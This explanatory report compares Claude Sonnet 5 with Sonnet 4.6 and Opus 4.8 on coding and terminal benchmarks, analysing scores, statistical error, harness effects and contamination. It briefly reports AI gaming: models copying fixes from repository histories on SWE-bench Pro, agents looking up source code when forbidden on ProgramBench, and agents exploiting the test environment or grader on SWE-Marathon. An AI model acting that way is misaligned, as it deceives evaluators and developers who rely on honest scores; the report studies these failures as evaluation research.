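# How Claude Sonnet 5 performs on agentic, coding and computer-use tasks compared with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8

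## The three models, Anthropic's claim and how agents are scored

Claude Sonnet 5 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 30 June 2026. Anthropic built it with agentic work in mind, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. This report compares it with Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced, released on 17 February 2026, and Opus 4.8, a larger and more expensive model released on 28 May 2026.

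Sonnet and Opus are tiers in Anthropic's range of models, with Haiku below them and Mythos (with its public version, Fable) above. The middle model was named Sonnet because "Sonnet is a medium-sized poem," as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explains in an article by IBM. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the tiers differ in how hard a problem a model can reliably handle, and in price and speed, rather than in subject.

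Opus 5 succeeded Opus 4.8 at the same price on 24 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*), and Opus 5.5 succeeded Opus 5 on 22 September. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents it as "a clear upgrade over Claude Sonnet 5". This report therefore compares models from the first half of 2026.

### What Anthropic claimed

When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on cheaper models with many of Opus's capabilities. It released Sonnet 5 a month later. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5's performance "is close to that of Opus 4.8, but at lower prices", and called the model "a substantial improvement over its predecessor" in reasoning, tool use, coding and knowledge work. Further down, it wrote more cautiously that with more effort, Sonnet 5 "can match Opus 4.8 on some tasks".

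Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a longer technical document published the same day, contains the phrase "near-Opus intelligence at Sonnet pricing", but its summary also says that "in almost all cases it trails our Opus and Mythos-class models". Both statements can be true, because a model can trail by a small margin in almost every case, but someone who read only the announcement could easily take "close" to mean "about equal". Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* reported the claim as "approaches performance of Opus 4.8".

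Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* used similar language, saying that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches Opus-level intelligence". The Opus model at the time was Opus 4.6, two versions before Opus 4.8, so the standard implied by "near Opus" changes as new Opus models are released.

The claim has three parts, each of which could be true without the others: Sonnet 5 is better than Sonnet 4.6, it is near Opus 4.8, and it is cheaper than Opus 4.8. The first is the easiest to check, since Sonnet 5 only has to outscore Sonnet 4.6 by more than chance would produce. The second is harder to check because Anthropic doesn't say how small the gap with Opus 4.8 has to be. On price, Anthropic charges by the token, the fragment of text in which a model reads and writes, and a Sonnet 5 token costs two fifths as much as an Opus 4.8 token. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.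 Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) says that the larger model can cost less per task on work that is hard for the smaller one.

### One run of an agent

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. In an invented example, the agent has to fix a meeting-room booking program that accepts bookings that end before they start.

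The harness, the software around the model, makes a fresh copy of the program on an isolated machine. It sends the model the bug report and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a search of the code for "end time". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, which completes one turn.

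On the next turn the model receives everything so far and opens the file the search found. Over the next few turns it adds a check on the times, runs the program's existing tests, sees one fail and corrects its mistake. The run stops when the model replies without calling another tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or length.

A small program then grades the work by running tests that the agent never saw. The tests check that a booking that ends before it starts is now rejected, and that everything that worked before still works. The agent's own opinion of its work doesn't affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

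Many tasks, such as writing a market report, have no such check, so a person or another language model with a list of criteria has to grade them. Model graders are cheap and flexible, but Anthropic warns that their grades vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against those of human experts.

The loop also explains why two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. Each turn starts from the whole conversation so far, so a small early difference carries forward. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs by agents on open-weight models and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies.

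### What a score depends on

A score belongs to a model and a harness together. The size of the effect can be startling. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 coding tasks in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other. A comparison between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore means most when both ran in the same harness, and even then the harness may suit one of them better. (Some writers use the word for the outer layer of software too. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an "evaluation harness" is whatever fetches the code, starts the agent, runs the tests and produces the final number.)

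The effort level is a setting that controls how much a Claude model thinks and acts before it finishes. Its five values are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The same model tends to read more files, call more tools and check more of its work at higher effort, and goes straight to the action at lower effort. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as a signal, not a strict budget, so a model on low effort may still think at length about a hard problem.

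All three models default to high effort, but the amount of work this involves differs between them. According to Anthropic's guidance, Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Sonnet 4.6 also has no xhigh level. Anthropic normally tests Sonnet 5 at max effort and averages the results over five trials, noting any exceptions test by test. Scores obtained this way are closer to a ceiling than to what a customer gets at the default setting.

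The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. It is a reasonable summary but doesn't show how consistent the agent is. An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time has a Pass@1 of 60%, and so does one that has a 60% chance of solving each task. A user soon learns which tasks to give the first agent, whereas the second might fail at any task but often succeeds on another try. Two related measures show this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 75% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

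Finally, contamination occurs when a test's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, or in web pages the model can search during the test. An agent that has seen the answer gets credit for work it didn't do. If all three Claude models had seen the same answers, their scores would all be too high, but their ranking might stay the same. A leak that reached only Sonnet 5 would be a bigger problem, because it would make the model's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 look larger than it is.

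Anthropic blocks known sources of answers in its web-search tests. In one of them, it also has another Claude model read every transcript for signs that the agent found the answers, and it marks confirmed cases wrong. For some mathematics tests, it picked problems too recent to be in the training data. The strongest protection is a set of held-out tasks, which the test's owner keeps private so that no developer can train on them.

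### Three calculations

The simplest way to put a number on "near Opus" is the share of the gap closed. Write S4.6, S5 and O4.8 for the three models' scores on a test:

share of the gap closed = (S5 − S4.6) / (O4.8 − S4.6)

Suppose Sonnet 4.6 scores 50, Sonnet 5 scores 65 and Opus 4.8 scores 70. Sonnet 5 has gained 15 of the 20 points between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so it has closed 75% of the gap. A share above 100% means Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.8.

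Now suppose the scores are 68, 69 and 70. The share is 50%, but this figure isn't informative, because one more point for Sonnet 5 would make it 100% and one fewer would make it zero. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in the share is about 1.2 to 1.4 times that size divided by the gap (for shares between zero and 100%). An error of 1.5 points in each score therefore makes the share uncertain by about 10 percentage points when the gap is 20, and by about 100 when the gap is 2. The share also doesn't measure how far behind Sonnet 5 remains. If Sonnet 5 closes half of a 40-point gap, it is still 20 points behind, which few people would call near.

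So how large are the errors? If a model solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The score will land within two standard errors of the true value about 19 times in 20, so an observed 60% is compatible with anything from about 50% to 70%. Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. The formula is less reliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against formulas of this kind below a few hundred tasks, and two of Anthropic's coding tests have 150 and 89 tasks.

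Five runs of the same 100 tasks generally measure an agent less precisely than one run of 500 tasks, because the error has two sources. One is luck within a run, which averages out over repeated runs. The other is the choice of tasks, which repeated runs don't change. Running the test again adds no information about the steady agent above, because all of its error comes from the choice of tasks. The erratic agent's error is all luck, so repeating tasks works as well as adding new ones.

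Real agents fall in between. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and 50 are hard, with a rate of 30%. The average is again 60%, and the error on one run is again 4.9 points. Five runs reduce the error to 3.5 points, but no number of runs can reduce it below 3.0.

Experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that the irreducible part can be large. One of their agents solved an average of 31.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The formula gives an error of 2.1 points for that score. Errors combine as squares, so luck within the run accounts for less than a quarter of the total squared error, though this estimate comes from only ten runs.

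Chance can still make scores misleading. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises the same experiments, reports that detecting a true gain of 2 points took about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36, compared with Anthropic's standard of five.

When the models attempt the same tasks, a hard set of tasks lowers all their scores, so some of the error cancels in the difference between two scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Wang (2025), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones. They require each model's result on each task, which a table of averages doesn't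 include.

The last calculation is for tests where a judge looks at two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. From many such choices, the testers fit an Elo rating for each model, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 1500 should beat one rated 1400 in 64% of comparisons. A lead of 200 points raises that to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* equates a 121-point lead with a win rate of about 67%, which fits the formula.

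Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. A rating of 1500 is not "7% better" than one of 1400. The share of the gap closed is still valid, since it uses only differences. Ratings can also shift as new models and comparisons are added, so they need a date (Anthropic gives 17 June 2026 for those in the system card). The judge's choice records only which piece of work was better, so a 64% win rate doesn't show how much better the winning work was.

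## Anthropic's tests of coding in software repositories

Anthropic tested its models on two kinds of work in repositories, which store a project's files and a record of every change to them. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair or extend an existing program, and ProgramBench tests whether it can rebuild a program from scratch. Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on both but came close to Opus 4.8 mainly on ProgramBench.

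### How a SWE-bench task works

When users of an open-source program find a bug, they describe it in a public post called an issue. A developer then submits a fix, usually with tests to show that it works. SWE-bench builds its tasks from these issues and fixes. The harness restores the repository to its state before the fix and gives the agent the text of the issue. The agent finds and edits the relevant code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

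The developer's own tests then determine the result, and the agent never sees them, as in the booking example. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the tests fail on the old code and the rest pass. All must pass after the fix, so the agent gets no credit if even one fails.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew its tasks from 12 Python repositories. OpenAI had 1,699 of the tasks each reviewed by three engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, including C and Ruby, from 42 repositories according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). SWE-bench Multimodal uses issues that include images, such as screenshots and design mock-ups.

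SWE-bench Pro is a harder variant from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks require changing only one or two lines. They left out trivial edits, and their average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Of Pro's 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and Scale AI holds out the other 858.

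One Pro task comes from Open Library, a site that aims to have a web page for every book ever published. Its import tool looked up missing book details on Amazon and in a database called ISBNdb, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. Along with the issue, the agent receives a list of requirements written by people who had seen the tests. For example, if Google Books returns several results for one book number, the program must log a warning and skip the book. The list also gives the names of new functions, because the hidden tests call them by name and a good solution that used different names would fail.

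### Scores on the four variants

On Pro, Anthropic reports 63.2% for Sonnet 5 and 58.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. The share of the gap closed is therefore

(63.2 − 58.1) / (69.2 − 58.1) = 5.1 / 11.1 ≈ 46%

If Anthropic used the 731 public tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the 46% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the models attempted the same tasks.

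| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.1% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.9% | 78.3% | 84.4% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | not reported | 28.1% | 38.4% | – |

The Verified and Multilingual scores for Sonnet 4.6 come from the system card Anthropic published with that model in February. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first, its Verified score rose only to 80.2%.

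Sonnet 5's gain on Multilingual is about seven tasks out of 300, or roughly one standard error, so it is weak evidence of improvement. On Multimodal, Sonnet 5 scores more than ten points below Opus 4.8.

Describing these results as "close to Opus 4.8" is generous. Sonnet 5 also scored below Opus 4.7, the previous Opus model, on all four variants. On Pro, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort level matched Opus 4.7's best result of 64.3%, which is about what Sonnet 5 scored at max effort.

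### Why Verified no longer separates strong models

Both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 solve more than 85% of Verified, and many of the tasks that strong models still fail are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious problems that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One of these tasks is to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

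That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the test. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored higher, so each must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers close to impossible (on average at least 8 for Sonnet 5 and 25 for Opus 4.8).

A model might do this by guessing what the tests want, or by remembering the answer. OpenAI probed three models from different companies and found signs of memorisation in all of them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could name the file changed in one fix and quote a comment from it word for word. OpenAI didn't probe Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Anthropic screens its results for memorisation, but Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 5 by only 17 tasks, and better programming, guessing and memory could each account for some of that lead.

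The fault rate is disputed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors. Even at that rate, 25 to 50 tasks would have errors, which is more than the difference between the two models.

### Faults and leaks in Pro

In February, OpenAI advised switching to Pro. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of those to be broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, counted 249 broken tasks.

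Some faults make a task too hard. In an Open Library task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space, but the hidden test required two. Others make a task too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register for a site without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. The audit also found a test that passes only if the program gives the wrong answer.

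Competing firms have their own reasons to criticise Pro. Datacurve, which makes a rival test, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Still, several groups working separately have found the same kinds of fault.

The effect of faulty tasks on the comparison depends on the fault. A task that every model passes, or every model fails, adds nothing to the gaps between their scores. If 30% of the tasks were like this, Opus 4.8 would lead Sonnet 5 by 8.6 points on the remaining tasks, compared with 6.0 on the full set, but Sonnet 5 would still have closed 46% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

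Leaked answers could change the share itself, because a repository's history may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from these histories. Cursor, which makes a code editor, then examined 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at max effort. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that the model had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off the internet, the model's score fell by 14 points, which is more than Opus 4.8's lead over either Sonnet.

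Anthropic's own runs may have been better protected than Cursor's, but its description of Pro has changed. The system card for Opus 4.8 says that Pro has "no public ground-truth leakage", while the one for Sonnet 5, published a month later, says "reduced". If either model looked up more answers than the other, the scores overstate its relative performance.

### Rebuilding a program from scratch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can recreate a program without existing code or internet access. The benchmark uses 200 open-source programs, from small terminal utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets only the compiled program (the binary) and its documentation. It can run the binary any number of times, but file permissions stop it from reading the binary's contents. It has to write source code and a build script that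 together produce a program with the same behaviour.

An agent rebuilding a small utility might read the manual, run the original on a few inputs and note what it prints, including error messages. It then writes its own version in any programming language and compares it with the original. It has to decide for itself which cases to try and how to organise the code.

To produce the hidden tests, Yang and colleagues had another agent run the original program on many inputs and record its behavior. The typical task has 770 tests, which check results such as printed output and changes to files. The tests don't depend on the source code, so a program with a completely different design can still pass.

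Under the official scoring, an agent solves a task only if it passes every test. None of the nine models in the original experiments, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, solved a single task. Sonnet 4.6 passed at least 95% of the tests on 1.6% of tasks, compared with 3.0% for Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $27.09 per task, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, even though its tokens are cheaper.

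Anthropic changed the test in three ways:

- It removed 34 tasks on which the original program itself passed less than 90% of the hidden tests, a sign that those tests are unreliable. On the 166 that remain, it counts only the tests that the original passes.
- It reports the share of hidden tests passed, so partial solutions earn credit.
- It gives the agent five successive episodes. Each begins with the code left by the previous one and a fresh context (the text the model can draw on at once) of up to a million tokens.

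Sonnet 4.6 scored 52–74%, Sonnet 5 scored 76–86% and Opus 4.8 scored 80–90%. The lower number in each range is the pass rate after one episode and the higher number is the rate after five, so the range shows how much the agent gained by continuing to work.

After one episode, Sonnet 5 had closed 86% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 (24 of 28 points), and after five it had closed 75% (12 of 16). Opus 4.8 was four points ahead of Sonnet 5 both times. Sonnet 5 passed more tests after one episode than Sonnet 4.6 did after five. These results support Anthropic's claim much better than any of the SWE-bench results do. But part of Sonnet 5's advantage over Sonnet 4.6 is speed, because its lead halved when both had more time.

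Yang and colleagues consider the test pass rate useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. An 86% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the program works. After five episodes, Sonnet 5 still fails 14% of the tests and Opus 4.8 fails 10%. The relative difference between these failure rates is larger than that between the pass rates, 86% and 90%.

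Memorization may affect scores here too, since the original source code is public. Yang and colleagues tried to limit it by making agents use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but hardly changed for Sonnet 4.6, which could mean that the Opus models rely more on memorized code. But the three GPT models in the experiment did better under the same rule, which makes the result hard to interpret.

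When Yang and colleagues instead allowed internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21%. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed, but the result suggests that Opus models may not be the only ones that gained from leaked answers on Pro.

### Exploit development

Sonnet 5 remained far behind Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, which are programs that use a bug to make other software do something it shouldn't. In a test on the Firefox 147 browser, neither Sonnet model produced a full working exploit, whereas Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of attempts. With partial successes included, Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.8%, Sonnet 5 13.2% and Opus 4.8 68.8%, so Sonnet 5 closed only 7% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in its announcement that it "did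 not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks".

### Vague requests and code quality

SWE-bench and ProgramBench provide good evidence that Sonnet 5 is better than Sonnet 4.6 at tasks with a precise target, either a written specification or a program to imitate. Many real requests are vaguer. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names from SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

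With less guidance, agents write more varied solutions, and the hidden tests reject some good ones, so only part of the drop comes from misunderstanding vague requests. Neither form of Pro is therefore a good measure of how well agents understand such requests. A sensible developer might ask what the user wants before starting, but an agent working on SWE-bench has nobody to ask.

Passing hidden tests is also weak evidence that a colleague would approve the code in review. A patch can pass even if it duplicates existing code or is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues found that ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals. Sonnet 4.6's functions were on average 46% longer than those they replaced. Neither Anthropic's pass rates nor the official scores penalise this, although FrontierCode, a test from the AI company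 Cognition, grades some aspects of how a patch is written.

Anthropic's tests also omit longer projects. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) notes that most agent tests cover short tasks, such as a single code change or a small ticket. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of its own 20 tasks, which took an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test environment or the grader instead of doing the work as intended.

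## Terminal tasks and the effect of the test software

Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent can work on a computer through typed commands alone. On version 2.1, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 and nearly tied with Opus 4.8. Some coverage put Sonnet 5 ahead of Opus 4.8, but only by comparing scores from different harnesses. On later, harder versions, Opus 4.8 has a clearer lead.

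### How a Terminal-Bench task works

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, which range from training a model to system administration, according to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a test script and a Docker environment, as Epoch AI explains. The environment is isolated and behaves like a small separate computer. Every task comes with a solution that a person has checked, according to Terminal-Bench.

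The `bn-fit-modify` task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data-science libraries, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Either approach can pass because the test script checks only the result.

Each attempt passes or fails, and its time limit is measured in real time. Anthropic points out that a model on slower servers completes fewer turns within the limit, so its score can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

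The tasks themselves need maintenance. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, describe a task from the first version that depended on YouTube. The site kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Version 2.0 replaced that version in November 2025, but by the following May it needed repairs of its own. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists 28 tasks that version 2.1 fixed:

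- Nine relied on outside software or services that had since changed.
- Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach.
- The rest had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

The repairs alone raised Opus 4.6's score by 12.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are not comparable.

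### The gain over Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic reports scores of 80.4% for Sonnet 5 and 67.0% for Sonnet 4.6 on version 2.1. It ran both models on the same machines in a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Sonnet 5's score is an average over five attempts at each task, or 445 attempts in all.

With 89 tasks, the standard error is about 4.2 points for Sonnet 5, 5.0 for Sonnet 4.6, and 6.5 for the difference between them. The 13.4-point gain is just over twice that. This calculation overstates the error because it ignores the repeated attempts and the shared set of tasks, both of which reduce it, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

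The different effort levels are a bigger problem. Sonnet 5 ran at xhigh and Sonnet 4.6 at high, so the 13.4-point difference reflects both a better model and a higher effort setting. Sonnet 4.6 has no xhigh level. Anthropic could have run it at max, but reports no score at that level.

On a later version of the test, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored 39% at high effort and 44.4% at xhigh, a difference of 5.4 points. If Sonnet 5 also gained that much from the higher setting, its lead over Sonnet 4.6 at equal effort would be about 8 points. This is only a guess, since both the model and the tasks were different, but a customer who switches from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 at the default setting will probably gain less than 13.4 points.

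A second measurement, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), was also lower, with a gain of 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The firm ran it before the release, as part of a wider set of tests in support of Anthropic. The benchmark has so few tasks that gains of 9 and 13.4 points are compatible with each other. Both point to a real improvement of uncertain size.

### Two scores for Opus 4.8

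Anthropic has published two scores for Opus 4.8 on this test, and they are 8.1 points apart.

The system card for Opus 4.8 reports a score of 74.6%, from a run by Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, in a harness called Terminus-2. The system card for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, gives Opus 4.8 a score of 82.7%, from Anthropic's own run in mini-SWE-agent. Both runs used high effort and five attempts per task, but the harness and the machines were different.

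Anthropic says it switched from Terminus-2 because the software timed out too often. Terminus-2 sends commands through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, and its method of waiting for commands to finish is slow. At xhigh effort, it had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent, which made the scores "noisier and less legible". Timeouts also tend to lower scores because they cut off attempts that might have succeeded.

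The machines probably account for less of the difference than the harness. Harbor and Anthropic both ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent at xhigh effort, and it scored 81% on Harbor's setup and 83% on Anthropic's. That two-point gap is much smaller than the 8.1-point difference, but it comes from only one model, and chance could move either score by a few points.

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 explains the choice of harness but gives no score for Opus 4.8 on this test. The system card for Opus 4.8 gives a score of 74.6%.

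Vellum's *Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained* charts Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 80.4% for Sonnet 5, 74.6% for Opus 4.8 and 67.0% for Sonnet 4.6, citing the Sonnet 5 system card. It attributes Sonnet 4.6's score to Terminus-2, although Anthropic ran that model in mini-SWE-agent. Park (2026), in *Sonnet 5 Beats Opus on Key Agentic Benchmarks*, also wrote that Sonnet 5 outperformed Opus 4.8, with a score of 80.4%.

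The choice of score makes a large difference to the share of the gap closed. With the mismatched score it is

(80.4 − 67.0) / (74.6 − 67.0) = 13.4 / 7.6 ≈ 176%

and with all three models in the same harness it is

(80.4 − 67.0) / (82.7 − 67.0) = 13.4 / 15.7 ≈ 85%

Sonnet 5 didn't overtake Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. The score that would have shown this was published three weeks before Sonnet 5 came out.

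### How close the near-tie is

With mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 5 scores 2.3 points below Opus 4.8, a difference of about ten attempts out of 445. The same pessimistic calculation gives a standard error of 5.8 points for the difference. If all the error came from random variation between attempts at the same task, averaging five attempts would reduce it to 2.6 points, the lowest it could be. The deficit is smaller than either figure, so it could easily be due to chance.

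A test with 89 tasks is too small to show whether the two models are close. Opus 4.8 leads by 2.3 points, but two standard errors either side gives a range from a 14-point lead for Opus 4.8 to a 9-point lead for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also ran at a higher effort setting than Opus 4.8, which ran at high.

Terminal-Bench's own runs of both models in Claude Code gave 78.9% for Opus 4.8 and 74.6% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8's 4.3-point lead in this harness is again within the noise. Sonnet 5's 74.6% happens to match Opus 4.8's score in Terminus-2, so the two results are easy to confuse.

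### Memory limits and other infrastructure

Scores depend on the infrastructure as well as the harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

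The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that went over it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's cloud provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks and harness under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's score barely changed up to the threefold setting, because most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory also let the agent solve tasks in ways that hadn't been possible before.

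A memory limit favours some models' habits over others'. In the Bayesian network task, an agent that installs the data-science libraries under a tight limit runs out of memory before it starts writing its solution, while an agent that writes the mathematics from scratch has no trouble.

The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest, about as much as Sonnet 5's 5.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 in Vellum's chart. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were slower when busy, but it didn't measure this.

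Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. It matched them for the three models here, running all three on the same type of cluster with the standard time limits and a memory ceiling of three times the recommended amount. Memory is therefore a good reason to distrust the comparison between 80.4% and 74.6%, but a weaker reason to distrust the one between 80.4% and 82.7%, where the small number of tasks and the unequal effort matter more.

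### Harder versions of the test

By mid-2026, strong models were solving so many of the 89 tasks that the test no longer separated them well. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists the top two models at 87.64% and 87.27%, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases.

Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 under its original name, FrontierBench, with 74 harder tasks that include formal proofs, computer-aided design and physics simulation as well as programming. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 solved 21.1% and Sonnet 5 solved 14.6%. In Anthropic's own run with mini-SWE-agent, the scores were much closer, at 18.7% for Opus 4.8 and 17% for Sonnet 5.

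Version 4.0 followed in August. It is a revision of 3.0, not a new test, because Terminal-Bench now raises the first number whenever a change requires models to rerun the tasks. Its developers removed eight tasks, two because the latest models solved them every time and two because solutions had become public. They fixed another 19 tasks and gave every task a time limit of eight hours so that timeouts would rarely affect the result. They set the time and memory limits by following the method from Anthropic's infrastructure study.

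Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports scores on the remaining 66 tasks for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, both run at max effort in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 solved 23.6% (±3.6 points) and Sonnet 5 solved 12.4% (±3.1 points), where the margins reflect variation between runs.

| Version | Reported by | Harness | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | 80.4% | 82.7% | 2.3 |
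| 2.1 | Terminal-Bench | Claude Code | 74.6% | 78.9% | 4.3 |
| 3.0 | Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | 17.0% | 18.7% | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | Terminal-Bench | Claude Code | 14.6% | 21.1% | 6.5 |
| 4.0 | Snorkel AI | Claude Code | 12.4% | 23.6% | 11.2 |

Opus 4.8 is ahead in all five comparisons. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because versions 3.0 and 4.0 share most of their tasks, but the consistent lead makes it unlikely that the models perform equally well.

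The harness matters here too. On both versions that ran in two harnesses, Sonnet 5 is closer to Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, though each difference is small enough to be chance. Still, developers use Claude Code, so its results, which are less favorable to Sonnet 5, may be the better guide for them.

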